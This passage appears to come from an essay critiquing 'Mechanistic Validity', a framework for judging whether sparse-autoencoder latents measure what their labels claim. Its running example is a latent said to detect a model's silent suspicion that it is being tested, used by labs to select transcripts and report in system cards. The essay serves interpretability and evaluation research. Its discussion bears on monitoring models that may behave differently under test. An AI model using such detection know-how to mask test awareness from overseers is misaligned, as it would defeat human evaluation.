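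In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced a way to separate the thing measured from the method used to measure it. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* applies their approach to neural networks. Suppose a researcher measures both suspicion and exam-like wording, each with a latent and a linear probe. The latent and the probe for suspicion correlate at 0.4, while the two latents correlate at 0.7. The suspicion latent therefore agrees less with another measure of suspicion than with a measure of something else, so she has little reason to believe that it measures suspicion. Before giving up on it, she should check transcripts where only one of the two is present, since suspicion and exam-like wording may nearly always occur together in her data.

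Mechanistic Validity builds on this tradition. Its page *The Five Validity Types* lists five "lenses", each from a different discipline:

| Lens | Borrowed from | What it asks about the suspicion latent |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Philosophy of science | Is "suspicion of a test" a clear concept, and do independent methods find it? |
| Measurement | Measurement theory | Are the readings reliable, and clearly different from those on an untrained model? |
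| Internal | Neuroscience | Does the latent cause the behaviour? |
| External | Pharmacology | Does the effect hold on other prompts and models, and at other strengths? |
| Interpretive | Interpretability research | Does the description go further than the evidence? |

The framework rates SAE features, its term for latents, "weak" overall under all five categories. Most are in the lowest of five tiers, "proposed", and even the strongest only approach the next, "causally suggestive". These ratings mean that researchers have not assembled the evidence, not that the features are unreal. The framework marks many of its criteria "not tested", and studies from 2026 have partly addressed several of these.

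| Criterion | New evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of steering | Duan measured them for 300 latents in each of four models | Effects on abilities such as factual accuracy |
| Control for other explanations | Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared latents with random directions | Comparison of different steering methods |
| Stability across training data | Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on different texts share some features | Tests on models that generate text |
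| Presence in other models | *SharedSAE* and *One Adapter Pair per Model* use one dictionary for several | Agreement without training that aligns the models |
| Agreement with another method | Liu and Han found moderate overlap with ICA | Comparison with probes for the same concepts |
| Response to near misses | Liu and Han's sentences, for single latents | Systematic tests across a dictionary |

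"Not tested" was too strong for side effects even at the time. Duan cites a 2024 study by O'Brien and colleagues in which steering with SAE latents improved safety behaviour but harmed unrelated abilities, and the RAVEL score already measured whether editing one fact left others unchanged. New evidence also need not raise a rating, since a moderate overlap with ICA, for example, is not very encouraging.

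### Replacement or missing step

Construct validity is most useful where the chemical standard helps least. A chemist can assume that sodium is a real substance, and a regulator can compare a biomarker with patient outcomes. With silent suspicion, we can neither assume that it exists nor check the latent's reading against an outcome, so testing a network of predictions is probably the best available way to tell whether the reading reflects what the label describes. In medicine, establishing what a reading means is called qualification.

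The framework's measurement lens is a version of the chemical standard. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* notes that pharmacologists validate an assay before they use it to judge a drug. But the framework has no equivalent of an intended use. Mechanistic Validity treats a claim as only as strong as its weakest dimension, which is sensible for the claim that a latent is how the model represents suspicion. A laboratory that applied the same rule when using the latent to choose transcripts would reject a good tool, for example because the latent has no counterpart in other models.

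The order of work is also open to dispute. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* states that "Construct gates everything", because nobody can interpret later results without a definition that is independent of the discovery method. But the makers of early thermometers improved their instruments without a settled definition of temperature. The framework's page on the five types of validity allows researchers to work on several at once, as long as they say which evidence is missing. On that reading, construct validity adds a step for claims about a model that the chemical standard lacks, while the intended use still determines which other steps are necessary and how much error is acceptable.

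### Exploration and unearned authority

Many researchers use dictionaries of latents to look for ideas, and requiring them to validate every latent first would be a mistake. They would spend their time validating latents that yield no useful ideas, and might never examine the unusual ones that do. Medicine also exempts research tools from this kind of requirement.

The allowance should end when someone reports the idea as a finding. Hu and colleagues warn that mechanisms found in a model should suggest hypotheses about the outside world, not replace independent tests of them. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a clear procedure for moving from idea to finding, which doesn't restrict how the researcher came up with the idea. She derives a prediction from the supposed mechanism, registers it before generating any test data, and checks it on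 models that played no part in the discovery. She then runs controlled interventions and tests on unfamiliar inputs.

A formal standard can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Mechanistic Validity tries to prevent this by not combining its ratings into one score, but its tiers and thresholds can still seem more settled than they are. Its page *The Five Validity Types* places "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported", while its *Measurement Theory* page reverses the order. *The Five Validity Types* also says that no published paper has reached the top tier, "validated", but the *Case Studies* page puts two claims about toy models there, with the qualification "within scope".

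One of the thresholds has a faulty justification. The framework defines reliability as the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the errors. *Measurement Validity* requires a reliability of at least 0.7 and says that an instrument below this adds more noise than signal. By the formula, the error variance exceeds the true-score variance only when reliability is below 0.5. A limit of 0.7 may still be a reasonable convention, but a laboratory that adopted it for the paper's stated reason would be relying on a mistake.

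The word "validated" carries a similar risk. A developer could truthfully call its suspicion latent "validated" after accepting it for choosing transcripts with four kinds of cue. Readers of a system card might then assume that the latent can show a model is unaware of being tested, a use for which the laboratory in this example had rejected it.
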